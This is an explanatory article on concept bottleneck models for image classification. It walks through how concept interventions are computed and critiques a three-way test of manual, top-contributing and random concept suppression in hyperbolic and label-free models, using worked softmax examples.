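# Manual, Top-Contributing and Random Concept Interventions: Testing Whether Concept-Based Models Can Be Debugged by Human Correction

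## Concept-based models and what it means to correct a concept

A concept-based model is a classifier that works in two stages. It first scores an input for properties with human-readable names, such as "striped", "indoor" or "electrical equipment", and then predicts a class from those scores. The properties are the model's concepts, and a concept's score for one input is its activation. The best-known family is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), in which the prediction depends on the input only through the activations. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the family in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, but systems for recognising faces and animals used human-specified attributes in the same way in 2009, before networks trained straight from pixels to labels overtook them in accuracy. Interest has since revived, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more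 than 100 papers, nearly all of them published since 2020.

Much of the interest in concept-based models comes from the promise that a person who sees a wrong prediction can look through the named intermediate scores for a wrong concept, correct it and get a new prediction without retraining. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this promise on misclassified images by suppressing either the strongest concept that was truly absent, the strongest concept whether or not it was present, or a random concept. What such a test can show depends on how the model computes its scores, who decides which concepts are present, and what counts as a repair.

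### From input to concepts to class

Knab and colleagues illustrate the two stages with a picture of a living room. The first stage, a deep network, outputs 0.8 for "indoor", 0.6 for "brightness", 0.1 for "outdoor" and 0.8 for "bed", although there is no bed in the room. The second stage receives only these four numbers and predicts "bedroom".

Write the activations as a vector $a$. In most of these models the second stage is linear, so the class scores are

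$$s = Wa + b,$$

where $W$ holds one weight for each pair of class and concept and $b$ holds one constant per class. The softmax function turns the scores into confidences that add up to one:

$$p_y = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The contribution of concept $i$ to class $y$ is its weight times its activation, $w_{y,i}\,a_i$. A class's score is the sum of these contributions plus the class's constant, so a person can read the explanation of a prediction directly from the model.

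Suppose the weights for "bedroom" are 3 for "bed" and 1 for "indoor", the weights for "living room" are 1.5 for "indoor" and 1 for "brightness", and all other weights are zero. "Bedroom" then scores 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2 and "living room" scores 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8. If these are the only two classes, the confidence in "bedroom" is 80%. Setting the concept "bed" to zero lowers the score for "bedroom" to 0.8 and leaves "living room" at 1.8, so the model now predicts "living room" with 73% confidence.

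Concept-based models differ in two ways that matter later. The second stage need not be linear. Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer for birds but a small three-layer network for knee x-rays, and such a network has no fixed weight by which to multiply a concept's activation. The scale of the activations also varies. Some models output a probability, while others rescale each concept to have mean zero over the training images, so that an activation of zero means "about average" rather than "absent".

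### Where the concepts come from

The original method relies on people to label each training image with a class and a value for every concept, and the first stage learns to predict the concept labels. Koh and colleagues used the Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 dataset (CUB), now a standard test bed, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with 312 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. A single crowdworker, not a birding expert, supplied each annotation, and the labels are noisy. For example, one worker may call a belly red where another calls it rufous. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow received that label. They then kept only the 112 attributes that at least ten species shared.

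The vote removes noise, but the label now describes the species rather than the bird in the photograph. Some birds look different from most of their species because of their sex or age. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* that a bird photographed from behind may still carry the label for a striped breast. So even in the field's best-annotated dataset, the "true" value of a concept is partly a convention. The CBMs got about 3% of concepts wrong when measured against these labels. They got 20 to 24% of species wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

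Few datasets have annotations this dense, and Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to do without them. They start from a network that someone has already trained and leave it unchanged. For each concept they take 50 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and record the network's embedding of each image, meaning the vector of numbers it computes internally. A linear classifier finds the boundary between the two sets of embeddings. The direction perpendicular to that boundary becomes the concept's vector $c_i$, and the activation for a new image $x$ with embedding $f(x)$ is

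$$a_i = \frac{\langle f(x), c_i \rangle}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}.$$

The images that define "striped" can come from a different dataset than the one the model has to classify. If no such images are available, the word alone can define the concept, provided that the network is the image half of CLIP, a model that maps pictures and text into one shared space. The text half then turns the word "stripes" into a concept vector. The researchers also built a hybrid version that adds a second predictor running straight from the embedding to the class. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small everyday images, this raised accuracy from 52% to 68%, close to the original network's 70%, but part of each prediction now bypasses the concepts.

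The label-free CBM (LF-CBM) also automates the concept list. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, things commonly seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. Filters then removed phrases that were long, nearly duplicated others, were too close to the class names or matched nothing in the training images. CLIP scored every training image against every remaining phrase. The concept layer is a linear map from a trained network's features, fitted so that each output tracks CLIP's score for its phrase across the images. For the large image collection ImageNet, the procedure produced 4,505 concepts without anyone labelling images for them.

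Neither method normally comes with a record of whether a given test image contains a bed. The post-hoc model learned "bed" from other pictures, and the label-free model learned it from CLIP's outputs. A concept may therefore not measure what its name suggests, and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) identifies two causes. The pictures used to teach the concept may look different from the pictures in the task, or the image-text model may make the same mistake consistently, such as detecting a boat wherever there is water. Unlike random labelling errors, which tend to cancel out in training, consistent errors become part of what the concept measures.

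They tested this on synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, whose true concepts are known. An LF-CBM trained on CLIP's scores classified 99% of the images correctly, but its concept activations were correct only 56% of the time. On ordinary photographs, concept layers made of random directions were almost as accurate as layers of named concepts. High classification accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a concept labelled "bed" detects beds, and any test that requires a concept to be "truly absent" must confirm its absence without relying on the model.

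### The sparse final layer

With 4,505 concepts, an unrestricted linear layer would give every class 4,505 contributions, far too many for anyone to inspect. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore trained the final layer with an elastic-net penalty, which adds to the training loss a term of the form

$$\lambda\left[\alpha \lVert W \rVert_1 + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W \rVert_2^2\right].$$

The first part penalizes the absolute size of each weight and drives most weights to exactly zero. The second penalizes squared size and keeps the remaining weights moderate. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, the first part dominates. They tuned $\lambda$ until each class had 25 to 35 non-zero weights. On ImageNet, this left 34,550 non-zero weights out of about 4.5 million, and the model reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unrestricted network. Uyterlinde and colleagues use the same kind of layer with the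 same $\alpha$.

### Changing a concept by hand

A concept intervention changes one or more activations and recomputes the prediction from the new values. Koh and colleagues introduced it to CBMs so that, for example, a radiologist who sees that what the model scored as a bone spur is an image artefact can overwrite the score. Instead of a radiologist, their experiments used an oracle, which simulates a perfect expert by reading the correct concept values from the dataset. On the x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with their true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

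The bird models were harder to correct because, in two of the three training variants, the second stage took in unbounded scores, so a true value of 0 or 1 could not be copied over. The researchers instead set each score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its training values. They also corrected related concepts together, assuming that a person asked about a wing would name its colour rather than answer yes or no for each colour. Accuracy rose substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of concepts. One x-ray model got slightly worse when it was given the true concept values, because its training had emphasised the final grade so heavily that its concepts no longer matched the real ones.

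Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic, because the oracle never makes mistakes and every bird of a species has the same labels. They also stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the world itself. For example, swelling may help a model predict arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for "swelling" can then improve the prediction, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient.

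An intervention of this kind is a local edit, which applies to one prediction and leaves the model unchanged. Yuksekgonul and colleagues contrast it with a global edit, which changes the weights and so can affect every prediction. For example, if every table in the training data had a dog beside it, the model may have learned to count "dog" as evidence for "table". Setting the weight between "dog" and "table" to zero corrects this for all images.

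The right edit depends on the source of the error. Oikarinen and colleagues sorted their ImageNet model's mistakes into wrong or ambiguous class labels, missing concepts, wrong activations and wrong final-layer weights. Only a wrong activation calls for a concept correction. In their example, the model mistook a strainer for a poke bonnet, a kind of hat, with an activation of 2.70 for "a hat". Setting that activation to zero changed the prediction to "strainer". A wrong weight can cause a wrong prediction even when every important concept is right. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Unified Framework for Debugging Concept-based Models*, base a procedure on this difference, in which the user first checks whether the available concepts are good enough to yield the correct answer, then fixes the weights if they are or the concepts if they are not.

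A changed prediction does not show which fault was present. If the living room in the earlier example were part of a studio flat and did contain a bed, setting "bed" to zero would still yield "living room" with 73% confidence. But the edit would replace a true value with a false one, and the real fault, too much weight on beds, would remain.

### What debugging by correction requires

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of work on language models, defines explanation-based debugging as fixing or mitigating a trained model's bugs using feedback that people give in response to explanations. Under this definition, concept correction requires that a person can find the faulty concept, that the model responds to the correction, and that the response fixes the error without causing others.

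Finding the fault depends on how many concepts there are and how clear they are. Bontempelli and colleagues ask that each concept be meaningful and easy to interpret. Under older design principles for explanatory debugging, summarised in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), the system should also avoid overwhelming the user and make changes easy to undo. Bogani and colleagues measured how well people do in favourable conditions. Their participants had to tell two species of sparrow apart, with six concepts on the screen and photographs chosen so that all six were visible. They changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones, so people can tell the difference. The other errors remained partly because about a third of the participants never changed anything. Correcting a label-free model with 30 active weights per class and phrases from GPT-3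 is more demanding than this task.

Correcting a concept can change the prediction only if the concept has enough weight in the classes competing for that prediction and the same information does not reach the output by another route. The hybrid post-hoc model's second predictor is such a route by design. A plain CBM may have a hidden one, because a concept's activation can carry more information than the concept's name describes, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

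The last requirement is stricter than a fall in the wrong class's confidence. The model must assign the corrected image to its true class, because with hundreds of classes the lost confidence can go to another wrong one. Harm to other predictions is easy to overlook because a local edit doesn't affect other images. This harm occurs when someone "corrects" a prediction that was already right, which can happen in real use because nobody knows beforehand which predictions are wrong. An experiment that edits only misclassified images, like the simulation by Uyterlinde and colleagues, can measure how strongly a model responds and how often its prediction becomes correct, but it cannot detect this harm.

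## The three-way intervention test, step by step

Uyterlinde and colleagues designed the test to demonstrate a feature of their own model, the hyperbolic concept bottleneck model (HypCBM). When someone suppresses a concept in HypCBM, the model also suppresses the narrower concepts under it, so one edit can remove several related mistakes. They compared HypCBM with an LF-CBM, which has no such mechanism. A program chose every concept and made every edit, even in the "manual" condition, which simulates a person who knows what is in the picture.

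### How HypCBM scores a concept

HypCBM gets its scores from HyCoCLIP, a model related to CLIP that places pictures and phrases in a shared hyperbolic space. Volume in such a space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, which leaves room for a tree of concepts. General phrases such as "animal" tend to lie near the centre and specific ones such as "dog" further out. Each phrase has a cone that opens outwards from it, and HyCoCLIP was trained to place more specific phrases and matching pictures inside that cone.

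A concept's activation measures how far inside its cone the image falls. Let $\phi_i$ be the angle, measured at the concept, between the cone's axis and the direction of the image, and let $\omega_i$ be the angle between the axis and the cone's edge. The activation is

$$a_i = \max\left(0,\ \eta - \frac{\phi_i}{\omega_i}\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets how generous the model is. For CIFAR-100 the researchers used 1.4. If a cone's edge is 50 degrees from its axis, an image 30 degrees from the axis gets an activation of 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. The activation reaches zero only at 70 degrees, so an image somewhat outside the cone still activates the concept.

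To choose $\eta$, they used WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning, to find the value that best separated true pairs, such as "Persian cat" and "cat", from random pairs. The two groups overlap, so any threshold will activate some concepts that do not apply. The WordNet method worked poorly for SUN397, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, so they tuned $\eta$ for accuracy on held-out images instead.

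Most of HypCBM's activations are exactly zero, so it is clear which concepts are active. An LF-CBM gives almost every concept a nonzero score, so the researchers applied a threshold that left it with as many active concepts, on average, as HypCBM. They say this effectively turns the LF-CBM's scores into on-or-off values.

### One image through the test

For each image, the procedure is as follows:

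1. Take a test image that the model classifies wrongly, and note the wrong class and the model's confidence in it.
2. List the active concepts and compute each one's contribution to the wrong class.
3. Choose one concept by the manual, top-contributing or random rule.
4. Subtract an amount $\Delta$ from that concept's activation, suppress its descendants too if the model is HypCBM, and recompute the prediction.
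5. Increase $\Delta$ and repeat, recording the confidence in the original wrong class each time.

The recorded confidences form the response curve. A steep fall means that the model gives up its mistake after a small edit.

For example, suppose a model misclassifies a locker room as a server room. Three active concepts support the mistake: "metal cabinets" with a contribution of 1.2, "electrical equipment" with 0.9 and "a door" with 0.1. The picture contains metal cabinets and a door but no electrical equipment. The top-contributing rule picks "metal cabinets" and so suppresses a concept that is present in the picture. The manual rule skips the cabinets and picks "electrical equipment". The random rule is equally likely to pick any of the three.

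If the strongest concept is absent from the picture, the manual and top-contributing rules select the same concept. Uyterlinde and colleagues do not report how often this happened. The frequency matters because two conditions that usually edit the same concept will produce similar curves for any model.

### How a suppression spreads

If there is no animal in a picture, there is no dog in it either. But in a model that treats concepts as independent, setting "animal" to zero leaves "dog" active, and "dog" may keep supporting the wrong class. In HypCBM, setting "animal" to zero automatically deactivates "dog" as well.

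In the researchers' example, HypCBM classified a photograph of a locker room as a server room, perhaps because rows of metal lockers look like server racks. Suppressing "electrical equipment" alone left the prediction wrong. When the suppression also spread to "circuit breaker" and "technical equipment", the prediction changed to "locker room". This is the only image for which the researchers compare HypCBM with and without spreading, so it is unclear how often spreading changes the outcome.

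HypCBM finds a concept's descendants with the same cones. A phrase counts as a descendant if its angle from the parent's axis is smaller than $\omega$ times a widening factor. The factor is needed because specific concepts have narrow cones that would miss many of their own descendants. The researchers estimated it by fitting a line to 4,504 parent-child pairs from WordNet:

$$\eta_{\text{text}} \approx 8.62\,(r - 0.09),$$

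where $r$ is the length of the parent's vector, which grows with distance from the centre. The cone itself narrows according to $\sin \omega \approx 0.253/r$.

These two effects nearly cancel. At $r = 0.27$, the smallest value HypCBM allows, $\omega$ is about 70 degrees and the factor is 1.55, so the limit is 108 degrees. At $r = 0.5$, $\omega$ is 30 degrees and the factor is 3.53, so the limit is 107 degrees. Between these values, the limit never drops below about 104 degrees. A phrase at 90 degrees, directly to the side of the parent, is therefore within the limit, so the rule can include neighbours as well as descendants. The locker-room example may contain a neighbour, since "technical equipment" sounds broader than "electrical equipment". The researchers fitted the line to true pairs only and do not report how many unrelated phrases fall within the limit. The line also follows the typical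 pair, so the rule will miss many true descendants that need a wider limit.

Spreading from a parent also requires the user to find the parent among the active concepts. Uyterlinde and colleagues checked this on SUN397 with parent-child pairs confirmed by WordNet. At $\eta = 1.4$, the value they chose for this dataset, 46% of active child concepts had an inactive parent. The LF-CBM did worse, at 57%.

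They also tried using WordNet's hierarchy to spread edits in the LF-CBM and found no measurable benefit. But WordNet contained only 101 of the 613 CIFAR-100 concepts and 618 of the 1,935 SUN397 concepts, and none of the top-contributing concepts had valid children there. Edits to those concepts could not spread, so the result is weak evidence on whether spreading could help an LF-CBM. Both models used the same list of concepts, so HypCBM's own parent-child pairs would have allowed a better test.

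Other models pass corrections up to broader concepts. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) introduced a model that discovers narrower concepts inside the ones it was trained on, such as "contains onions" inside "contains vegetables". If an expert marks "contains onions" as present, the model marks "contains vegetables" as present too. It also sets the other kinds of vegetable to zero, which is wrong for a picture with both onions and carrots. If the expert marks onions as absent, only the onion score changes. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) extended the design to deeper trees. In both studies, correcting the discovered concepts could raise accuracy, but for some concepts it had no effect or lowered accuracy.

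Hill and colleagues also asked 20 people whether the discovered concepts were examples of their supposed parents. The participants agreed 68% of the time, compared with 4% for randomly chosen words. Uyterlinde and colleagues report no such check of the parent-child pairs that HypCBM finds, although HypCBM's edits depend on those pairs.

*Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (2026) provides some independent support for editing general concepts. It describes a model with several layers of concepts, from general to specific, and tests it on misclassified images from ImageNet100, a smaller version of ImageNet. Corrections in the general layer gave the largest gain in accuracy per edit.

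### What happened to the predictions

In the manual condition, HypCBM's confidence in the wrong class fell more steeply than LF-CBM's. The top-contributing condition showed the same trend, and random edits had a negligible effect on both models. Uyterlinde and colleagues also report that the manual edits flipped HypCBM's prediction to the correct class "for 19% more samples than LF-CBM".

They take the manual result to mean that HypCBM is "highly responsive to valid human corrections". The flips are better evidence for this than the curves, which track only the wrong class. But the 19% is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Suppose the LF-CBM corrected 200 of 1,000 errors. HypCBM would then have corrected 238 if 19% is a relative increase, or 390 if it means percentage points. Either would be an improvement, but someone deciding whether checking concepts is worth the time needs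 to know which it was.

The two models may also have been tested on different images, since they misclassify different ones and the researchers do not say whether they tested each model on its own errors or both on the errors they share. The manual rule works only if at least one active concept is truly absent, and the researchers do not say how many images did not meet this condition. The main response curves show standard-error bands, but neither the text nor the captions give the number of images or name the dataset. The WordNet trial suggests that the datasets were CIFAR-100 and SUN397.

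They conclude from the top-contributing condition that the method could be useful for automated debugging, in which a program suppresses the strongest concept without anyone checking whether it is present. The evidence for this is weaker, because they report only the fall in confidence for this condition and no corrective flips, and the rule will sometimes suppress a concept that is in the picture. Flip rates for both conditions would show how much it helps to have a person identify which concepts are absent.

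The random condition is the negative control. Because its curves are flat, Uyterlinde and colleagues argue that the other effects come from "semantic relevance, not model instability". The flat curves make it unlikely that HypCBM's predictions change regardless of which concept is edited. They are weaker evidence about relevance, partly because a randomly chosen concept will usually contribute less to the wrong class than the top-contributing one.

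It is also unclear whether random edits spread to descendants. In the locker-room example, one targeted edit changed three activations. If a random edit changed only one, the targeted edits had an advantage unrelated to which concept the rule selected. Even if random edits did spread, a randomly chosen concept may have fewer descendants than the targeted one. Reporting the average number of activations changed in each condition would have settled this.

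### How could a program know that a concept is absent?

The manual condition requires a list of the concepts that are truly absent from each image. Uyterlinde and colleagues call these concepts "ground-truth absent" but do not explain where the ground truth comes from. Oikarinen and colleagues generated the concepts for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with GPT-3, and the HypCBM researchers used the same prompts for SUN397. Concept lists generated this way do not include labels for individual images. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviews 123 papers and lists the ten datasets most often used to develop CBMs. CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SUN397 are not among them, and all ten have problems such as noisy, missing or subjective concept labels.

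GPT-3 wrote its phrases class by class, so an easy solution would be for a program to treat a concept as absent whenever it is missing from the list for the true class. "Electrical equipment" would then count as absent from every locker room, including one with a fuse box on the wall. This rule would also make corrective flips easier to get, because it would select concepts that support the wrong class and have no obvious link to the right one. Suppressing them would tend to help the right class whatever the picture showed.

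Class lists written by a language model can also be badly wrong. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a trial in which ChatGPT chose which of CUB's bird attributes each species has. Its answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time. A CBM trained on ChatGPT's answers reached 68.5% accuracy, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human labels.

A program could instead judge each picture separately, as *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) does for chest x-rays. An image-text model scores every x-ray against every concept, and a clustering algorithm splits the scores into two groups, present and absent. Because the paper states this rule, anyone can check the labels or repeat the procedure. But the image-text model may make the same mistakes as the classifier it is supposed to correct.

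Skirzyński and colleagues show how much such shared mistakes can matter. They generated pictures of fictional robots, whose body parts are known exactly, and trained CBMs to tell two types apart. They then compared corrections from a simulated expert with corrections from a language model that looked at the picture. Both were right about 80% of the time, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, while the language model's achieved only 11%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

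Uyterlinde and colleagues did have human labels for one dataset, CUB. The HypCBM they trained on its annotated attributes reached at most 45% accuracy, which left many errors to correct. Running the manual condition on CUB images would have given "truly absent" a definite, if imperfect, meaning.

Better labels would not guarantee a better result, though. When Skirzyński and colleagues trained an LF-CBM on robot concepts written by a language model, it classified 72.7% of the robots correctly. Accuracy fell to 66.6% after they used the true labels to correct at most one concept per robot, and to 64.1% after they corrected every uncertain concept. They edited correct predictions as well as wrong ones and replaced each score with a yes or no, whereas the HypCBM test gradually lowers a score. The replacement appears to explain much of the loss, because accuracy fell by a similar amount when they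 rounded the model's own scores without correcting anything.

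## What the classifier's arithmetic guarantees in advance

HypCBM and the LF-CBM both have a linear final layer, so the weights in that layer determine in advance how much a given suppression will change a prediction. Some of the fall in confidence that Uyterlinde and colleagues recorded would appear in any model with such a layer, even if its concept names were meaningless.

### How far one edit moves a prediction

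Under the softmax formula, the ratio of the confidences in two classes $k$ and $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$\log\frac{p_k}{p_j} = s_k - s_j.$$

This quantity is the log-odds of $k$ against $j$. It is zero when the model is equally confident in both classes, and a value of 2.1 means odds of about eight to one.

Now subtract $d$ from the activation of concept $i$. The score of class $k$ falls by $d\,W_{ki}$ and the score of class $j$ falls by $d\,W_{ji}$, so the log-odds change by

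$$-d\,(W_{ki} - W_{ji}).$$

The constants and all the other activations cancel out, so the same edit moves the log-odds by the same amount on every image. Only the difference between the two weights matters. A concept that supports both classes equally can contribute a lot to each and still not affect the choice between them.

The confidence itself has the slope

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial a_i} = p_k\Big(W_{ki} - \sum_j p_j W_{ji}\Big).$$

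The sum is the concept's average weight across all classes, with each class counted in proportion to the model's current confidence in it. Suppressing a concept lowers the confidence in class $k$ only if the concept's weight for $k$ is above this average.

A positive weight for a class does not guarantee that the class becomes more probable. Rodríguez's *Interpreting Multinomial Logit Coefficients* shows this with a statistical model of the same form, which predicts whether young men in 1987 were in school, at home or working. With school as the baseline, being black has a coefficient of 0.31 for working and 0.81 for being at home. Because the coefficient for being at home is larger, the model's average probability of working is about four percentage points lower for black men than for other men with the same education and experience.

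With only two classes, the slope of the response curve is $p_k(1-p_k)(W_{ki}-W_{ji})$. The factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ is 0.25 at 50% confidence but only 0.01 at 99%, so the curve for a very confident mistake starts out almost flat. Once confidence starts to fall, it keeps falling as the concept is suppressed further, because suppression moves confidence towards classes that give the concept less weight. This lowers the average weight and leaves $W_{ki}$ even further above it.

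Sparsity makes an immediate fall more likely. In the ImageNet model that Oikarinen and colleagues built, each concept has a non-zero weight for about eight of the 1,000 classes on average, so a concept that supports the wrong class usually has an above-average weight for that class. The exceptions matter because similar classes tend to share concepts and to be confused with each other. In the same model, "citrus fruit" has a large weight for both "orange" and "lemon". If the model mistook a lemon for an orange, suppressing "citrus fruit" would lower both scores and might change little.

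### An invented example

This worked example uses the picture of a locker room that a model mistakes for a server room. The numbers below are invented and replace the contributions used for this picture earlier. There are two classes, both constants are zero, and four concepts are active.

| Concept | In the image? | Activation | Weight for "server room" | Weight for "locker room" | Confidence in "server room" after removal |
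|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cabinets | Yes | 0.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.77 |
| Electrical equipment | No | 0.8 | 3 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Row of doors | Yes | 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Floor | Yes | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 |

Before any edit, "server room" scores 3.15 + 2.4 = 5.55 and "locker room" scores 2.25 + 1.2 = 3.45. The log-odds are 2.1, which gives a confidence of 0.89 in the wrong class.

"Metal cabinets" adds 3.15 to the score for the wrong class, "server room", more than any other concept, so the top-contributing rule removes it. Removing it lowers that score by 3.15, but also lowers the score for the correct class, "locker room", by 2.25. The log-odds fall only to 1.2, and the model still predicts "server room" with a confidence of 0.77.

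The manual rule keeps the cabinets, which are really there, and removes "electrical equipment". This concept contributes less to the mistake than the cabinets do, but it contributes nothing to the right answer. The log-odds fall by 2.4 to −0.3, the confidence in "server room" drops to 0.43, and the prediction changes to "locker room".

A random draw might pick either of these or one of the other two. Removing "floor" has no effect because its weight is zero for both classes. Removing "row of doors" makes the mistake worse, since the doors were evidence for a locker room.

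### What a falling curve shows

The top-contributing rule picks the concept whose complete removal will lower the wrong class's score the most. The experiment then lowers that concept and records what happens to the wrong class. This is circular, because the rule already selects for the effect being measured. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) includes a proof that setting a feature to zero in a linear model changes the score by exactly the feature's weight times its value. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), any importance measure that meets three common requirements gives the same product when the model is linear, so switching to another such measure would not avoid the circularity.

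A large response in the top-contributing condition is therefore nearly guaranteed. The guarantee is complete for the wrong class's score but weaker for the confidence, which also depends on the competing classes. For example, if "locker room" had a weight of 4 for cabinets instead of 2.5, removing the cabinets would increase the confidence in "server room".

None of this arithmetic uses the concept names. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) trained models with linear layers on ImageNet100 using random strings such as "hboxpfschan" as concepts. The models still classified more than 85% of the images correctly, and a list of terms from Roman law worked about as well. This works because two linear maps in a row amount to a single linear map from the image's embedding to the class, whatever the values in between are called. When such a model makes a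 mistake, there is still a top-contributing concept, and suppressing it would usually produce a falling curve, but that curve would not show whether a person could understand or correct the model.

The fall in confidence can also come from deleting true evidence. Oikarinen and colleagues describe a hamper that their model classified as a shopping basket. The model's most active concepts included "a basket" and "a laundry basket", which reasonably describe a hamper, and they traced the mistake to the final-layer weights. Suppressing "a basket" might have lowered the model's confidence in "shopping basket", but only by making its description of the picture less accurate.

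Choosing concepts by their contribution does not have to cause this problem. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested a similar rule, which ranks concepts by the total size of their contributions to all classes. But they replaced the chosen concept with its true value instead of suppressing it. In the invented example, this would raise "metal cabinets" from 0.9 to 1 and the confidence in "server room" from 0.89 to 0.90. The curve would be nearly flat, as it should be when the model has already predicted the concept correctly.

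A fall in the wrong class's confidence also doesn't mean that the model will predict the right class. If the example has a third class, "walk-in pantry", with a weight of 4 for metal cabinets and zero for everything else, the confidence in "server room" starts at 0.79. Removing "electrical equipment", a valid correction, cuts it to 0.26. But the model now predicts "walk-in pantry" with a confidence of 0.40, ahead of "locker room" at 0.34.

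The same arithmetic applies to the manual condition, because the chosen concept also contributes heavily to the mistake. The arithmetic does not guarantee that the correction will flip the prediction to the right class, which depends on the evidence left after the false concept is removed. In the original two-class example, the cabinets and doors together give "locker room" 3.45 and "server room" 3.15, so the correction succeeds. If the weight of the doors for "locker room" were 1 instead of 2, removing "electrical equipment" would shift the log-odds by the same 2.4, but the confidence in "server room" would fall only to 0.57. The correction would be just as valid, but the prediction would still be wrong because the remaining fault lies in the weights.

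So the manual condition provides most of the evidence about whether mistakes can be corrected, and its flips are more informative than its curves. The top-contributing condition can also produce flips, but some may come from removing a concept that is present in the image.

### Comparing two models

The guarantee applies to both HypCBM and the LF-CBM, so it cannot by itself explain why HypCBM's curves were steeper. But the same formulas suggest several possible reasons unrelated to how correctable a model is.

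One difference between HypCBM and LF-CBM is the scale of their activations. HypCBM's activations cannot exceed $\eta$, which is 1.4 for CIFAR-100. Oikarinen and colleagues standardised each LF-CBM concept to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and on that scale "a hat" had an activation of 2.70. Subtracting 0.5 removes more than a third of even the strongest possible HypCBM activation, but less than a fifth of the activation for "a hat".

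Doubling every activation in the invented example and halving every weight leaves all the contributions and predictions unchanged. But subtracting 0.4 from the "electrical equipment" activation now lowers the confidence in "server room" from 0.89 to 0.82, rather than to 0.71 as in the original version. The original looks more responsive, although the two versions are the same model in different units.

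It is unclear which model this favoured in the experiment. Uyterlinde and colleagues describe the LF-CBM's activations as cosine similarities, which cannot exceed 1, but also say their threshold effectively turned the activations into on-or-off values. If they subtracted $\Delta$ from raw cosine similarities, the scale may have favoured the LF-CBM. Setting each concept's activation to zero would avoid the problem of units, because the shift in log-odds is then $a_i(W_{ki}-W_{ji})$, which does not change when the activations double and the weights halve. Even then, zero has to mean the same thing in both models, and on a standardised scale it means an average activation.

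Scale also affects the weights a model learns in training. Larsson (2025), in *The Choice of Normalization Influences Shrinkage in Regularized Regression*, found that under the elastic net and related penalties, the weight of a yes-or-no feature depends on how often the feature is present, and that the way features are scaled changes this effect. More generally, a concept with small activations needs a larger weight to have the same influence as one with large activations, and the penalty discourages large weights. Training HypCBM and the LF-CBM with the same $\alpha$ does not remove this difference. A common scale would help. *VLG-CBM* (2024), a paper on another concept bottleneck model, standardises the activations over the training set before fitting the final layer. If both models in the comparison did this, subtracting 1 from an activation would always mean subtracting one standard deviation.

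How much an edit changes the model's confidence also depends on the starting confidence. An edit that lowers the log-odds by 1 takes a confidence of 0.89 down to 0.75, but a confidence of 0.99 only down to 0.97. If one model makes its mistakes more confidently than the other, its curves will look flatter even when its log-odds move just as far. Plotting the log-odds would remove this effect.

The researchers matched the average number of active concepts in the two models, but this does not equalise their scales, weights or starting confidences. The matching may also have weakened the LF-CBM. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a similar threshold cut the LF-CBM's accuracy from 39.7% to 25.0% at a budget of five concepts, but made little difference at a budget of fifty.

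### Edits that spread

When an edit spreads to narrower concepts, as in HypCBM, the effects in a linear layer simply add up. If the edit lowers each concept $i$ in a set $S$ by $d_i$, the log-odds change by

$$-\sum_{i \in S} d_i\,(W_{ki} - W_{ji}).$$

Suppose the two-class example has a fifth concept, "circuit breaker", which is absent from the image but has an activation of 0.5, a weight of 2 for "server room" and a weight of zero for "locker room". The confidence in "server room" now starts at 0.96. Removing only "electrical equipment" lowers it to 0.67, which leaves the prediction wrong. Removing "circuit breaker" as well lowers it to 0.43 and corrects the prediction. Both edits start from the same weights and activations, so the second does better only because it removes more of the evidence for the wrong class.

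Whether this makes the comparison unfair depends on the question. For a user who wants to fix a prediction with as few actions as possible, removing several false concepts at once is a real advantage, and HypCBM should get credit for it. But the steeper curve then reflects the size of the edit and does not show that HypCBM responds more strongly to losing a given amount of evidence. Spreading a valid manual correction removes more false evidence, provided that the links between concepts are right. But spreading also magnifies the selection rule's mistakes. If the top-contributing rule suppresses a general concept that is present, spreading may remove several true concepts along with it.

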